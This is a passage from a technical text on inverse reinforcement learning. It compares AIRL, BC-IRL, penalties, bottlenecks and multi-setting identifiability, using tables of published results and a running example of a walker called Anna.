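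Two harder tests changed the dynamics between fitting the reward and using it. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going round a wall, on the left in training and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged simulated robot called the ant learned to run forwards, and then the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. The ant normally ran with its body turned sideways, so to move at all it now had to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs.

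They then ran the standard transfer test on each learned reward. The table shows average scores on the true task over five runs (higher is better).

| What the new policy learned from | Maze, wall moved | Ant, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-trajectory version, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
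| GAIL's old policy, no new training | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The comparison between the two AIRL rows is the most informative, because the methods differ only in whether the reward can depend on actions. When it could, AIRL's reward did about as badly in the maze as GAIL's old policy. It encouraged the point to take the old route, which the wall now blocked. AIRL's state-only reward was nearly as good as the true one. A state-only reward isn't enough, though, since the whole-trajectory version also had one and failed both tests.

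On the ant, AIRL reached only 41 percent of the score from the true reward. Qureshi and colleagues reran both tests and got almost the same fraction, 175.5 against 432.7. They attribute the low score to the true reward's penalty for large forces at the joints, which a state-only reward can't express. The task therefore violated one of the theorem's conditions. The ant trained on AIRL's reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. Restricting the reward to states can hurt plain imitation for the same reason. In Fu and colleagues' tests on the running robot, it cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892.

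In Fu and colleagues' appendix, the reward term g is a linear function of the state, while h is a two-layer neural network. This may matter a great deal, because a linear function has very few adjustable numbers and can't form a ridge along the demonstrated path. The good result in the maze is therefore evidence for AIRL's split combined with a very simple reward, and the table doesn't separate their effects.

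Later attempts to reproduce the results were less successful. In Gleave and colleagues' similar maze, AIRL's reward failed even before the wall moved. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which changes the algorithm that trains the learner, could not train the disabled ant to walk using the learned reward. The paper suggests that the leg lengths in the original test may have made relearning easier. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) left AIRL out of its main results on simulated robots because AIRL's training was unstable.

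However, some of AIRL's bad results are weak evidence about its rewards. *oIRL* (2020) reports average scores for AIRL of 0.64 and 0.11 on two kinds of altered maze, against 1.00 for a policy trained on the true reward. These AIRL scores came from running its old policy in the altered mazes, without training a new one on its reward.

### A different potential

Qureshi and colleagues wanted a reward that could depend on actions and still transfer. They kept the form of AIRL's discriminator but replaced the free function h with *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's next action influences the state that follows. They also changed the learner's objective to favour states with high empowerment, arguing that a learner that only tries to match the demonstrations settles into narrow behaviour, which leads to narrow rewards. Their method scored 348.4 on the disabled ant, about twice AIRL's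 score. In the maze it scored −7.0, compared with −8.1 for AIRL and −5.0 for the true reward.

These are good scores, but it is hard to see why the approach should work in general. If the discriminator ends at one half everywhere, as in AIRL, the learned reward satisfies

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + Φ(s) − γΦ(s′)

where Φ is empowerment. For deterministic dynamics this is exactly the family of rewards that fit any policy, with Φ in the place of the free function v. The method therefore picks one member of the family, and picks the right one only if the value the demonstrator places on being in a state happens to match her influence there. For a robot that must stay upright to run, that may be roughly true. A crossroads gives Anna plenty of influence over where she goes next, but that doesn't make it a place she wants to be.

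### The dispute over AIRL's guarantees

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the criticisms that AIRL imitates poorly, learns rewards that transfer poorly, and has an unsatisfactory proof. The paper mostly defends the method, and its experiments are more convincing than its theory.

The experiments compare two standard algorithms for training policies. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from the current policy's behaviour, while soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old experience and adds a bonus for randomness. Zhang and colleagues used each algorithm both inside AIRL and to train the new policy on the finished reward. They tested three pairs of mazes, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice as long, with five runs of each.

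Fitting the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best overall and came close to training with SAC on the true reward. Rewards fitted with SAC transferred badly, even though SAC had imitated the demonstrator better. Using PPO in both stages was competitive with the best combination only in the easiest maze. So the same kind of reward can look good or bad depending on which algorithm trains the new policy, which is another reason to check how that algorithm performs on the true reward.

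The good rewards also didn't depend on a lucky choice of when to take them. Zhang and colleagues took rewards from randomly chosen points in the last million steps of fitting, and these transferred about equally well.

Their explanation for SAC's failure is a theorem. They show that a state-only reward fitted with SAC contains an extra term,

γα E[log π(a′ | s′)]

where α is the weight on SAC's bonus for randomness. The term depends on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. But it appears only because Zhang and colleagues assume that the demonstrator maximises reward alone while the learner also gets the bonus. If both get the same bonus, as in Fu and colleagues' proof, the term cancels. The result is better read as a warning about a mismatch between the demonstrator and the model of the demonstrator than as a flaw in SAC.

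Zhang and colleagues also propose replacing the linking condition. In their three-state example, the middle state leads to each of the three states with probability one third, and the other two lead only to themselves. All three states are linked, but Zhang and colleagues argue that AIRL cannot recover the reward. This is right if the move from the middle state is pure chance, since the demonstrator then makes no choices that could reveal it. If the demonstrator instead chooses among three actions with deterministic results, her choices reveal the state-only reward up to a constant, and the linking condition gives the correct answer.

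Their replacement uses the matrix P, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's policy. The condition is

rank(P − I) = number of states − 1

where I is the identity matrix. In plain terms, this requires all walks to end up circulating in the same set of places, wherever they start. Unfortunately that is not enough to pin down the reward. The chessboard town meets the condition, since Anna can get from any corner to any other, yet even a state-only reward stays ambiguous there. Kim and colleagues' world of pure chance meets it too. The proof goes wrong by solving its equations for the case where the learned and true rewards already agree.

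A follow-up paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), has the same problem. It fills in the unknown matrix at random and shows that the rank condition almost always holds when there are many states. It concludes from this that poor transfer comes from the variance of policy training, not from AIRL itself. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the rank condition can hold when the reward is ambiguous. A random matrix is also a strange model of a town, because it lets every corner lead directly to every other.

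None of this undermines Fu and colleagues' result for deterministic dynamics, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that AIRL's rewards are often better than their reputation. But it is doubtful that an analyst can know in a real case that the conditions hold. The demonstrator's true reward may well depend on actions, and the analyst cannot tell from the split itself when it does.

### Judging a reward by the behaviour it produces

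BC-IRL changes the objective itself. AIRL raises the reward of demonstrated steps and lowers the reward of the learner's steps. BC-IRL asks a different question of the reward: if the learner trains on it a little, do the learner's actions get closer to the demonstrator's? Write ψ for the adjustable numbers in the reward and θ for those in the policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and use the current reward R to score the states it visits.
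2. Update the policy on those scores, making each action more likely in proportion to the reward G that followed it: θ′ = θ + α E[G ∇log π(a | s)], where α is the step size.
3. Measure how far the updated policy's actions are from the demonstrator's in the demonstrated states: L = E[(π(s) − a)²], where π(s) is the action that the policy with parameters θ′ chooses.
4. Work out how L would have changed if the reward had been slightly different, and adjust the reward to reduce it.

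The last step uses the chain rule:

dL/dψ = (dL/dθ′) × (dθ′/dψ)

The first factor shows which changes to the policy would bring it closer to the demonstrator, and the second shows how the reward affects the policy update. Behavioural cloning would use the first factor to correct the policy directly, but BC-IRL uses it only to correct the reward, and the policy improves only by training on that reward.

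The junction makes a small worked example, using probabilities in place of continuous actions. Let the learner turn right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and start it at 50 percent, with a reward of 0 at both G and D. The demonstrator turns right 73.1 percent of the time. With α = 1, the policy update adds 0.25 to θ for every unit by which G's reward exceeds D's, and each unit of θ changes the probability by about 0.25. So

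dL/dR(G) = 2 × (0.500 − 0.731) × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ −0.029

The derivative for D is the same with the sign reversed. The program therefore raises the reward at G and lowers it at D, and the next policy update makes a right turn more likely.

The second 0.25 is the probability of turning right multiplied by the probability of turning left. If the learner turned right 99 percent of the time, this product would be about 0.01, and the reward would barely change, however wrong the behaviour was. If the learner never tried one of the turns, the program could not learn from its behaviour what reward the destination of that turn should have.

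This is also why BC-IRL can give useful rewards away from the demonstrations. G includes the reward of every state the learner visits, so the program can adjust all of those rewards, and it raises the ones that steer the policy the right way. In Szot and colleagues' navigation task, for example, AIRL's learner may visit a point halfway between two arms of the X. The discriminator treats the visit as a sign of non-expert behaviour and lowers the reward there. BC-IRL may raise the reward at the same point if moving through it teaches the policy to head for the centre.

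However, BC-IRL compares actions only in the demonstrated states. Experience elsewhere affects those actions mainly because the policy is a neural network, so learning to move towards the centre from one place also changes how it moves from others. If the policy had separate parameters for every state, rewards would matter only in states the learner reached *after* a demonstrated one. BC-IRL's success in new places therefore depends on both the objective and how the policy network generalises.

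### What BC-IRL costs

Each reward update requires a derivative of a policy update, which is itself built from derivatives. These second-order gradients take memory and computing time, and both increase with the number of policy updates in each round because the program has to keep a record of every update. Szot and colleagues therefore made just one policy update per round. They found that other numbers of updates gave similar results during fitting on the open navigation task.

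As it stands, the method also can't be used with many popular algorithms, because the reward has to enter the policy update directly, as it does in PPO. In SAC and similar methods, the reward trains an estimate of future value and the policy learns from that estimate, so the reward affects the policy only indirectly. These methods make the best use of limited experience, and Szot and colleagues leave combining them with BC-IRL to future work. They tried a version with a planner and an exact model of the dynamics, which worked in the open navigation task but failed to learn a reward when there was an obstacle.

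Step sizes also need care. On the robot arm, moderate settings gave success rates of 89 to 100 percent during fitting. Raising the policy's step size to ten times the highest moderate setting reduced success to between 11 and 59 percent.

Carrying the policy over from round to round creates a subtler weakness. If the learner already matches the demonstrator, a reward of zero everywhere would leave the policy unchanged, so the actions would still match and L would be as low as possible. A reward can therefore minimise L even if it couldn't train a new policy. In the junction example, training can settle only when G and D have equal rewards, because otherwise the policy would keep changing. A bonus for randomness with a weight of 1 would give the correct reward difference of 1, but Szot and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001 in the navigation tasks.

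The example is unfavourable to BC-IRL because the demonstrator in it chooses at random. If the demonstrator always turned right, the reward at G would stay higher. Most of BC-IRL's rewards trained new policies well, so a useless flat reward is evidently not the usual outcome, but the weakness might help to explain the poor results in the obstacle task. Restarting the policy in each round would bring the objective closer to what the analyst needs, but it would take many more policy updates per round, and these updates are what make the method computationally demanding.

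### Why AIRL is the remedy in one paper and the problem in another

Fu and colleagues changed the dynamics by moving a wall or disabling two legs, while Szot and colleagues kept the dynamics the same and changed the starting points or the targets. A reward has to meet different requirements to work under each kind of change.

AIRL's split addresses ambiguity due to shaping but does nothing about missing coverage. If the council reroutes the footbridge, an entangled reward still gives credit for stepping onto it, and the split aims to remove that credit. If Anna instead starts from the unrecorded streets behind the railway station, there may be no misplaced credit to remove, but the program has little evidence for setting rewards there.

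Szot and colleagues implemented AIRL's main idea, which is to separate a state-only reward, g, from a shaping term, and they kept only g. AIRL's failures with the robot arm therefore can't be due to an implementation that left out this separation.

In principle, Fu and colleagues' theorem would also cover new starting points, because a reward that is correct in every state is correct wherever the agent begins. But the theorem assumes that the discriminator is optimal for every possible step, and in practice the discriminator trains only on steps the demonstrator or the learner has taken. Fu and colleagues had noticed this problem, and write in an appendix that rewards tend to "overfit to samples from the current iteration" and lose the guidance they gave to earlier policies. To reduce the effect, they mixed in samples from the previous 20 iterations, which is close to the remedy that Sapora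 and colleagues later tested more thoroughly.

The two papers also used different kinds of reward function. Szot and colleagues replaced the linear g with a neural network, which had a hidden layer of 128 units in the navigation task. A network of that size can easily form ridges like the X in AIRL's reward. A linear reward can't, but it also couldn't represent the bowl-shaped reward that BC-IRL found unless the state included something like the distance to the goal. Neither paper varied the form of the reward while keeping the setting fixed, so some of the disagreement about AIRL may be due to differences in how flexible its reward was.

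Szot and colleagues tested BC-IRL only on new starts and targets, so there is no corresponding evidence for it under changed dynamics. Its reward depends only on the state, which should help, and it has less need of a separate shaping term because the policy update already adds up later rewards. Both kinds of change may well occur at once, as when a robot with a worn joint has to reach a new place. *ConTraIRL* reports that reward transfer is unreliable for such unseen combinations. It tries to improve transfer by learning separate representations of the dynamics and the goal, each leaving out information about the other, and combining them to build the reward for a new pairing.

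## Restricting what the reward can express

Regularisation, a standard statistical method for reducing overfitting, offers a middle course between Fu and colleagues' linear reward and Szot and colleagues' neural networks. It keeps the reward flexible but penalises complexity. This can reduce the error from having few demonstrations, but it helps with ambiguity only when the restriction happens to exclude the wrong rewards and keep the right one.

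### A penalty is a tolerance

Without a penalty, MaxEnt IRL makes the predicted feature averages equal the demonstrated ones. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007) explain in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* that averages in a finite sample almost never equal the true averages. Requiring an exact match therefore almost always rules out the demonstrator's real behaviour. They were mapping where bird species live, often from a hundred sightings or fewer, but their formula for the probability of a location has the same exponential form as MaxEnt IRL's formula for the probability of a route.

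Suppose the analyst instead lets each predicted average miss the demonstrated one by up to β:

|f̄ⱼ − E[fⱼ]| ≤ β for every feature j

Of all the distributions that meet these looser conditions, the one with the highest entropy still has the exponential form, and its weights minimise

L(θ) + β Σ |θⱼ|

where L is the maximum-entropy loss. To see why, take the derivative for a feature with a positive weight. The penalty contributes β, so at the minimum the demonstrated average exceeds the predicted one by exactly β. If the gap is smaller than β while the weight is zero, the weight stays at zero. Penalising the weights is therefore the same as matching the averages only approximately.

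A squared penalty, (α/2) Σ θⱼ², leads to a different condition:

f̄ⱼ − E[fⱼ] = αθⱼ

Here there is no fixed tolerance, and a larger weight comes with a larger mismatch. In the penalised four-route example, α was 0.1, so each reward was ten times its gap.

In that example, Anna had walked along A three times and along B once. An absolute-value penalty with β = 0.15 gives A a reward of 1.50 and the other three routes exactly 0, so the predicted shares are 60 percent for A and 13.3 percent for each of the others. Under the squared penalty, her single walk along B was enough to give B a reward of 0.27.

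Dudík and colleagues also show how large the tolerance should be. For n features that lie between 0 and 1, and m independent demonstrations, the choice

β = √(ln(2n/δ) / 2m)

ensures that all the true averages are within β of the observed ones with probability at least 1 − δ. For four routes and δ = 0.05, this gives a tolerance of 0.80 with four walks and 0.16 with a hundred. A tolerance of 0.80 is so wide that the fitted reward is zero everywhere, which seems a fair response to four walks. In their experiments they used a more flexible rule that gives more tolerance to features that vary a lot between samples.

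With this β, the expected log loss on new demonstrations is at most 2β Σ|θⱼ*| worse than that of any weights θ*, including the best ones. This bound guards against overfitting, but it compares the fit only with rewards that the chosen features can express, and only on demonstrations from the same setting.

### Squared, absolute-value and smoothness penalties

An absolute-value penalty suits an analyst who has many candidate features and suspects that few of them matter. Going from 22 features to 2,200 widens the tolerance above by only about 30 percent. If the extra features are irrelevant, the corresponding guarantee for a penalty on the Euclidean length of the weight vector can get ten times worse. Dudík and colleagues note, however, that Euclidean penalties may do better in practice than their guarantee suggests. The absolute-value penalty also sets many weights to exactly zero, which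 makes the reward easier to interpret.

A squared penalty is easier to optimise than an absolute-value penalty and always gives a unique answer. It suits cases where many features each matter a little. When two features rise and fall together, the squared penalty spreads the weight between them, whereas the absolute-value penalty can be the same for many ways of dividing it.

A unique answer is not always well supported. Among rewards that fit equally well, a squared penalty favours the one with the smallest numbers, and that choice isn't based on evidence about the walker's goal. If the greener route is always quicker by a matching margin, the penalty splits the credit evenly between trees and minutes, whatever Anna likes. At the junction with the swapped streets, a very weak squared penalty picks the reward with 0.5 for turning right and 0.5 for being at G. With that reward, the walker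 goes to G too rarely after the swap.

Smoothness penalties, also called gradient or Lipschitz penalties, discourage steep changes in the reward between neighbouring states. They target ridges like the X in Szot and colleagues' task more directly than a squared penalty does, because a squared penalty limits the size of the reward, and a small reward can still be jagged. Smoothness penalties assume that neighbouring states are about equally desirable, which is reasonable on an open plane but wrong at a kerb, where half a metre separates the pavement from the traffic.

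There is recent theory on what penalties do for the speed of learning. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, study adversarial imitation with two penalties. One is a squared penalty on the reward, averaged over the states and actions that the demonstrator and the learner visit. The other is a KL penalty on policies that stray from a reference policy. With N demonstrations and K episodes of practice, they prove that the remaining error falls in proportion to

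1/N + 1/K

up to logarithmic factors, as long as both penalty strengths stay fixed above zero. Comparable guarantees without the penalties have the error falling only with the square roots of N and K. The gain comes from curvature. Squared terms give the objective a definite bowl shape, so a small error in the estimated averages can't move the solution far.

This result concerns faster imitation and does not establish transfer. Zhou and colleagues measure error on the penalised objective in the environment that produced the demonstrations, and their algorithm returns a policy. The penalty does not constrain the reward in states that neither the demonstrator nor the learner visits, and those states matter most from a new starting point.

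### Limiting what the discriminator can know

A discriminator can often separate demonstrations from the learner's behaviour by some incidental detail, and the detail then becomes part of the reward. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, restrict how much information the discriminator gets about each state. Their method works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each state into a list of numbers and adds random noise to them. The discriminator sees only this noisy code.
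2. The program measures how far the codes for different states depart, on average, from one fixed bell-shaped distribution. If every state's code followed that distribution exactly, the code would reveal nothing about the state.
3. The program compares this measure with a budget. It raises the penalty on information when the encoder exceeds the budget, and lowers the penalty when there is room to spare.

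Separating the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's without error takes one bit of information, so a limit below one bit forces some mistakes. The encoder has to keep the differences that best separate the two and discard the rest.

Peng and colleagues added this bottleneck to AIRL, fitted rewards in two mazes, and used those rewards to train new policies in mirror images of the mazes. The C-maze came from Fu and colleagues' tests, and the S-maze has two internal walls. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over five runs.

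| Method | C-maze, mirrored | S-maze, mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL with smoothness penalty | −9.1 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| AIRL with noisy encoder, no budget | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| AIRL with bottleneck | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| AIRL with bottleneck and smoothness penalty | −9.2 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Demonstrator | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the C-maze, the bottleneck clearly beat plain AIRL, but the much simpler smoothness penalty did just as well, and adding the bottleneck to it made no difference. In the S-maze, the smoothness penalty did not help by itself, and only the two together matched the demonstrator.

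The S-maze results are weak evidence about the effect of the information budget. The noisy encoder scored 62.3 without a budget, and the scores varied too widely for five runs to distinguish that from the 74.0 with one. Plain AIRL was also too unstable there to learn a meaningful reward, so some of the improvement came from better training and isn't evidence that the bottleneck removed overfitting from a reward that otherwise worked.

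### One reward for several groups of demonstrators

If the records cover only Anna, her detours down Mill Lane to post a letter look like a preference for that street. Adding records of neighbours who share her other habits but never go there makes the detours look accidental. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) uses this idea to build a penalty. The method keeps demonstrations from different people in separate groups and requires a single reward to be the best fit for every group at once.

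For maximum-entropy fitting, the penalty for each group is the squared distance between the group's feature averages and the predicted ones. Suppose Anna takes Mill Lane on three of her ten recorded walks, while Ben and Carla never take it. The pooled average is 0.1, and an ordinary fit matches it. The three people's gaps are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, so the penalties add up to 0.06. No weight on Mill Lane can close all three gaps. But a neural network computes the features, so the program can reduce the penalty by making the network less sensitive to Mill Lane. If all three people average 20 minutes a walk, a single weight on minutes can match all three averages, so the penalty for that feature is zero.

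In a small grid world, three groups of demonstrators took different paths from one corner to the opposite one, and one group supplied most of the data. Plain MaxEnt IRL and a version with a squared penalty both learned rewards that overfitted the recorded paths. With the invariance penalty, the learned reward reflected all three paths. In a second grid world, where all the demonstrators were heading right, a smoothness penalty simplified the reward but lost its general rise towards the right, which the invariance penalty recovered. Ovinnikov and colleagues judged these rewards from plots, and for the squared penalty they showed only one setting, which was rather weak.

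They then fitted rewards for simulated robots, changed the robots' body masses, and trained new policies from scratch. These are the average true scores for AIRL over five runs:

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

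Both penalties helped a great deal on most robots, but the smoothness penalty alone accounts for most or all of the gain on the walker, hopper and half-cheetah. The invariance penalty has its clearest advantage on the humanoid, where the smoothness penalty made results worse.

There are two reasons to discount the invariance column somewhat. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose penalty strengths separately for each robot, apparently using the same kind of transfer score that the table reports, and they tried four non-zero strengths for invariance but only two for smoothness. The demonstrators also varied little. Each robot's demonstrations came from a trained policy with random noise added to some of its actions, which is a poor substitute for people with different habits.

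The penalty can't remove a coincidence that all the groups share. If the greener route is also the quicker one for Anna, Ben and Carla, including all three doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The method also can't distinguish an accident from a value that only one person holds. If Anna takes Mill Lane because she loves its old houses, the penalty discards that preference too. This may be acceptable when everyone is demonstrating the same task, but it is a serious drawback when trying to learn what a particular person cares about.

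### Hiding where actions lead

AIRL removes credit tied to the old dynamics by making the reward depend only on the state. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) introduces DARL, which aims to keep rewards for actions. A reward function over states and actions can contain the shaping term γΦ(s′) only if it can predict the next state s′, so DARL tries to prevent it from doing so.

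One encoder processes the state and another processes the action, and the discriminator sees only the two codes. A third network tries to predict the next state from these codes. The encoders learn both to help the discriminator and to keep the third network from predicting the real next state any better than one drawn from elsewhere in the data. A weight η sets how much the second aim counts. The final reward averages discriminators saved every five rounds over 500 rounds of training, so it includes some that learned to classify clumsy early behaviour.

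Luo and colleagues tested the rewards on four simulated robots under randomly changed gravity. They measured reward consistency, the share of training updates in which the policy's learned reward and true reward changed in the same direction. DARL scored between 0.91 and 0.94. AIRL with a state-only reward scored between 0.29 and 0.61, and a bottleneck version of GAIL between 0.32 and 0.87. New policies trained on DARL's reward did about as well as policies trained on the true one.

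The consistency figures probably exaggerate the difference between the rewards, because each reward was scored on the policies it trained. Two rewards can easily agree when a policy improves steadily, but a stuck policy changes mostly at random, so they will agree about half the time even if both are reasonable. The scores of the new policies are better evidence, although they don't separate the effect of hiding the next state from the effect of averaging.

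An experiment on the half-cheetah separates them. With η at zero but the averaging still in place, the reward could be used to train a policy under the original gravity but failed completely under changed gravity. When η was too large, the encoders discarded information that the reward needed. This trade-off seems hard to avoid, because a robot's current position predicts its position a moment later very well, so removing all information about the next state would also remove most of the information about the current one.

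### Choosing the strength

All these methods have a strength to set, usually by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out demonstrations. Dudík and colleagues discuss this approach, which works well against sampling error because those predictions get worse when the penalty is too weak or too strong.

Held-out demonstrations from the same setting can favour the wrong penalty weight for transfer. In DARL's results, η = 0 looked fine under the original gravity but was the wrong choice for transfer. Ovinnikov and colleagues similarly found that their penalty made little difference while the reward was being fitted, and helped only when they trained new policies under changed dynamics.

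The remedy is to hold out a whole setting. Suppose the records include a fortnight when the footbridge was closed. The analyst can then proceed in this order:

1. Fit a reward at each candidate strength, using only walks from when the bridge was open.
2. Compute the behaviour that each reward predicts on the map without the bridge.
3. Keep the strength whose predictions best match the walks from that fortnight.
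4. Report the final accuracy on a third setting, such as walks to a different destination.

The last step matters because the best of many candidates will look better on the data used to select it than it really is. With several settings, the analyst can leave out each in turn and average the results.

A small held-out setting can only rule out bad choices of strength. If Anna is equally likely to take either of two detours, the share of ten mornings on which she takes one of them has a standard error of 16 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish two similar strengths. The chosen strength may also not suit the next change. Ovinnikov and colleagues found that the best value depended strongly on the data and the environment, and they say their method's main limitation is that it has no automatic way to set it.

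### A reward with eight features

Restricting the reward is appealing for language models because a classifier can tell demonstrations from a model's own answers by their style, as Fanconi and colleagues found. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) limited the reward to eight features of an answer. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness assigned by another language model, five describe the mix of topics, and the last is the answer's length.

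Their method, PARED, fits a simple classifier with 44 coefficients to these features, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. They used 2,000 demonstrations for adult users and 2,000 for children, and fitted a separate classifier for each audience. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, so the experiments test whether the method can recover a model's style of answering and provide no direct evidence about human values.

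Wiliński and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to copy the demonstrations, then trained it further on the learned reward. They froze the reward after the initial fit in one version, and kept refitting the classifier to the model's latest answers in the other.

With the frozen reward, the model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random demonstration above a random answer from the model, fell to 0.076. The model's answers therefore scored higher than real demonstrations about 92 percent of the time, even as they became less like them.

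Because the reward was so small, the researchers could find the cause in its coefficients. The adult classifier had coefficients of 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square, with length measured in units of 2,048 tokens. When an answer grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, those two terms alone multiply the estimated odds that it is a demonstration by about ten. Length also interacts with the other features, so this isn't the whole effect. Nothing in the demonstrations supports a preference for answers of 1,480 tokens. The classifier had learned a trend over the lengths in its training data, and the model followed that trend far outside their range.

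Refitting the classifier stopped the drift because, as longer answers became typical of the model and not of the demonstrations, the classifier stopped rewarding length. The average answer stayed near 648 tokens. The table shows how often another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Qwen model, excluding ties. The model that had only been fine-tuned was preferred in 79.0 percent of these comparisons.

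| Features in the reward | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Training on the frozen eight-feature reward therefore damaged a model that was already good. Removing length, one of the eight features, shrank the gap between freezing the reward and refitting it from 27.7 percentage points to 0.9.

The large drift occurred only when training began from the fine-tuned model, probably because that model already resembled the demonstrations. The AUC at the start of the refitted run was 0.522, barely above chance, so there was little real difference left to learn, and further training could easily exploit whatever the classifier had picked up.

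Refitting is a good way to improve the model, but a less good way to obtain a reward that can be reused. By the end of training the AUC was about 0.54, so the last classifier could hardly distinguish the model's answers from demonstrations. Like GAIL's discriminator, it may be of little use for training a new policy, though Wiliński and colleagues did not try this. The frozen seven-feature reward is more encouraging because it improved the model without being refitted.

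It is also unclear how much the demonstrations contributed. On a second model, Gemma 3-4B, PARED with refitting won 61.8 percent of comparisons after fine-tuning, while training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no learned reward, won 75.9 percent.

### When the restriction excludes the true goal

PARED's reward can't recover anything in the demonstrations that its eight features don't reflect, as Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge. For example, none of the eight directly measures whether an answer is true. If the demonstrators had cared mainly about truth, the classifier would have put the weight on whichever features correlated with truth. Similarly, the disabled ant's state-only reward couldn't directly account for forces at the joints.

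A restriction that excludes the true goal replaces overfitting with a systematic error, which is sometimes smaller. Suppose Anna takes route A on 40 percent of mornings and each of three other routes on 20 percent. One analyst fits a separate reward for each route without a penalty, so the predictions match the recorded shares. After n walks, the expected squared error summed over the four routes is 0.72/n. A second analyst wrongly assumes that Anna has no preference and predicts 25 percent for each route. The summed squared error is then 0.03 for any n.

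With ten walks, the restricted model predicts better even though its assumption is false, with an error of 0.03 against 0.072 for the unrestricted model. The errors are equal at 24 walks. After a thousand, the unrestricted model's error is below 0.001, while the restricted model's is still 0.03. A restriction that suits a small dataset may therefore need loosening as the dataset grows. Dudík and colleagues' formula does this by shrinking the tolerance in proportion to 1/√m.

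A poor fit to the recorded walks would eventually expose this mistake, but penalties and bottlenecks worsen the fit by design, which makes a poor fit harder to interpret. A practical check is to loosen the restriction and see whether predictions improve in a held-out setting. If they do, the restriction was probably excluding something Anna cares about. If they don't, she may still care about something that none of the recorded settings tested.

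## Choosing the conditions under which to observe

A restriction on the reward picks among the explanations that fit, whereas a change in the demonstrator's surroundings can rule some of them out. At the junction, a right turn led to G, and the walker turned right 73.1 percent of the time. Write x for the extra reward for turning right instead of left, and y for the extra reward for being at G instead of D. The logarithm of the odds of a right turn is log(0.731/0.269) = 1, so

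x + y = 1

and every way of splitting that 1 fits her behaviour. Now swap the streets and watch the same walker again. She turns left 73.1 percent of the time, so

y − x = 1

Only x = 0 and y = 1 satisfy both equations. A few walks from after the swap can show this, even though years of records from before it could not.

Before the swap, raising x and lowering y by the same amount has no effect on behaviour, whereas after the swap, raising both by the same amount has no effect. Each setting has its own set of reward changes that don't affect behaviour, and a change stays hidden only if it doesn't affect behaviour in any of the settings observed.

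### What two settings can settle

The reasoning extends to larger worlds. In each setting, the reward equals the logarithm of the policy plus terms in an unknown value function v. If the same reward lies behind the behaviour in both settings, the two expressions must agree for every state and action:

log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)]

Ten states and five actions give 50 equations in 20 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two settings differ enough, either no reward fits both policies or the reward is determined up to a constant. Sometimes a difference in discount factor alone is enough.

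*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that a computer can run to check whether two settings differ enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The test puts the coefficients of the unknowns in a matrix. With n states, the two settings pass exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. For example, two versions of a ten-by-ten grid pass if moves go in a random direction 40 percent of the time in one and 20 percent in the other.

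Two settings can look very different and still fail to reveal part of a person's reward. In the chessboard town, closing the footbridge might change most of Anna's routes, but every remaining block still leads from one colour to the other, so her routes don't reveal the bonus for black corners on either map.

Some parts of a reward can't be learned, however many settings the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes regardless of what the demonstrator does, as with the weather or the stock market. Anna's routes can show how much more she minds a muddy path than a paved one when it rains, but not how much she minds the rain itself, because it falls whichever route she takes.

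This kind of ambiguity is often harmless. In a grid where wind pushes the agent, demonstrations under four mixtures of winds left the reward undetermined, but a reward that fitted all four produced the optimal policy under a new mixture. More generally, Rolland and colleagues show that rewards learned in two settings are guaranteed to work in a third if and only if watching the demonstrator in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. But Anna's dislike of rain would matter if she were deciding whether to move to a drier country, because she would then be choosing her weather.

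### Settings that are too alike

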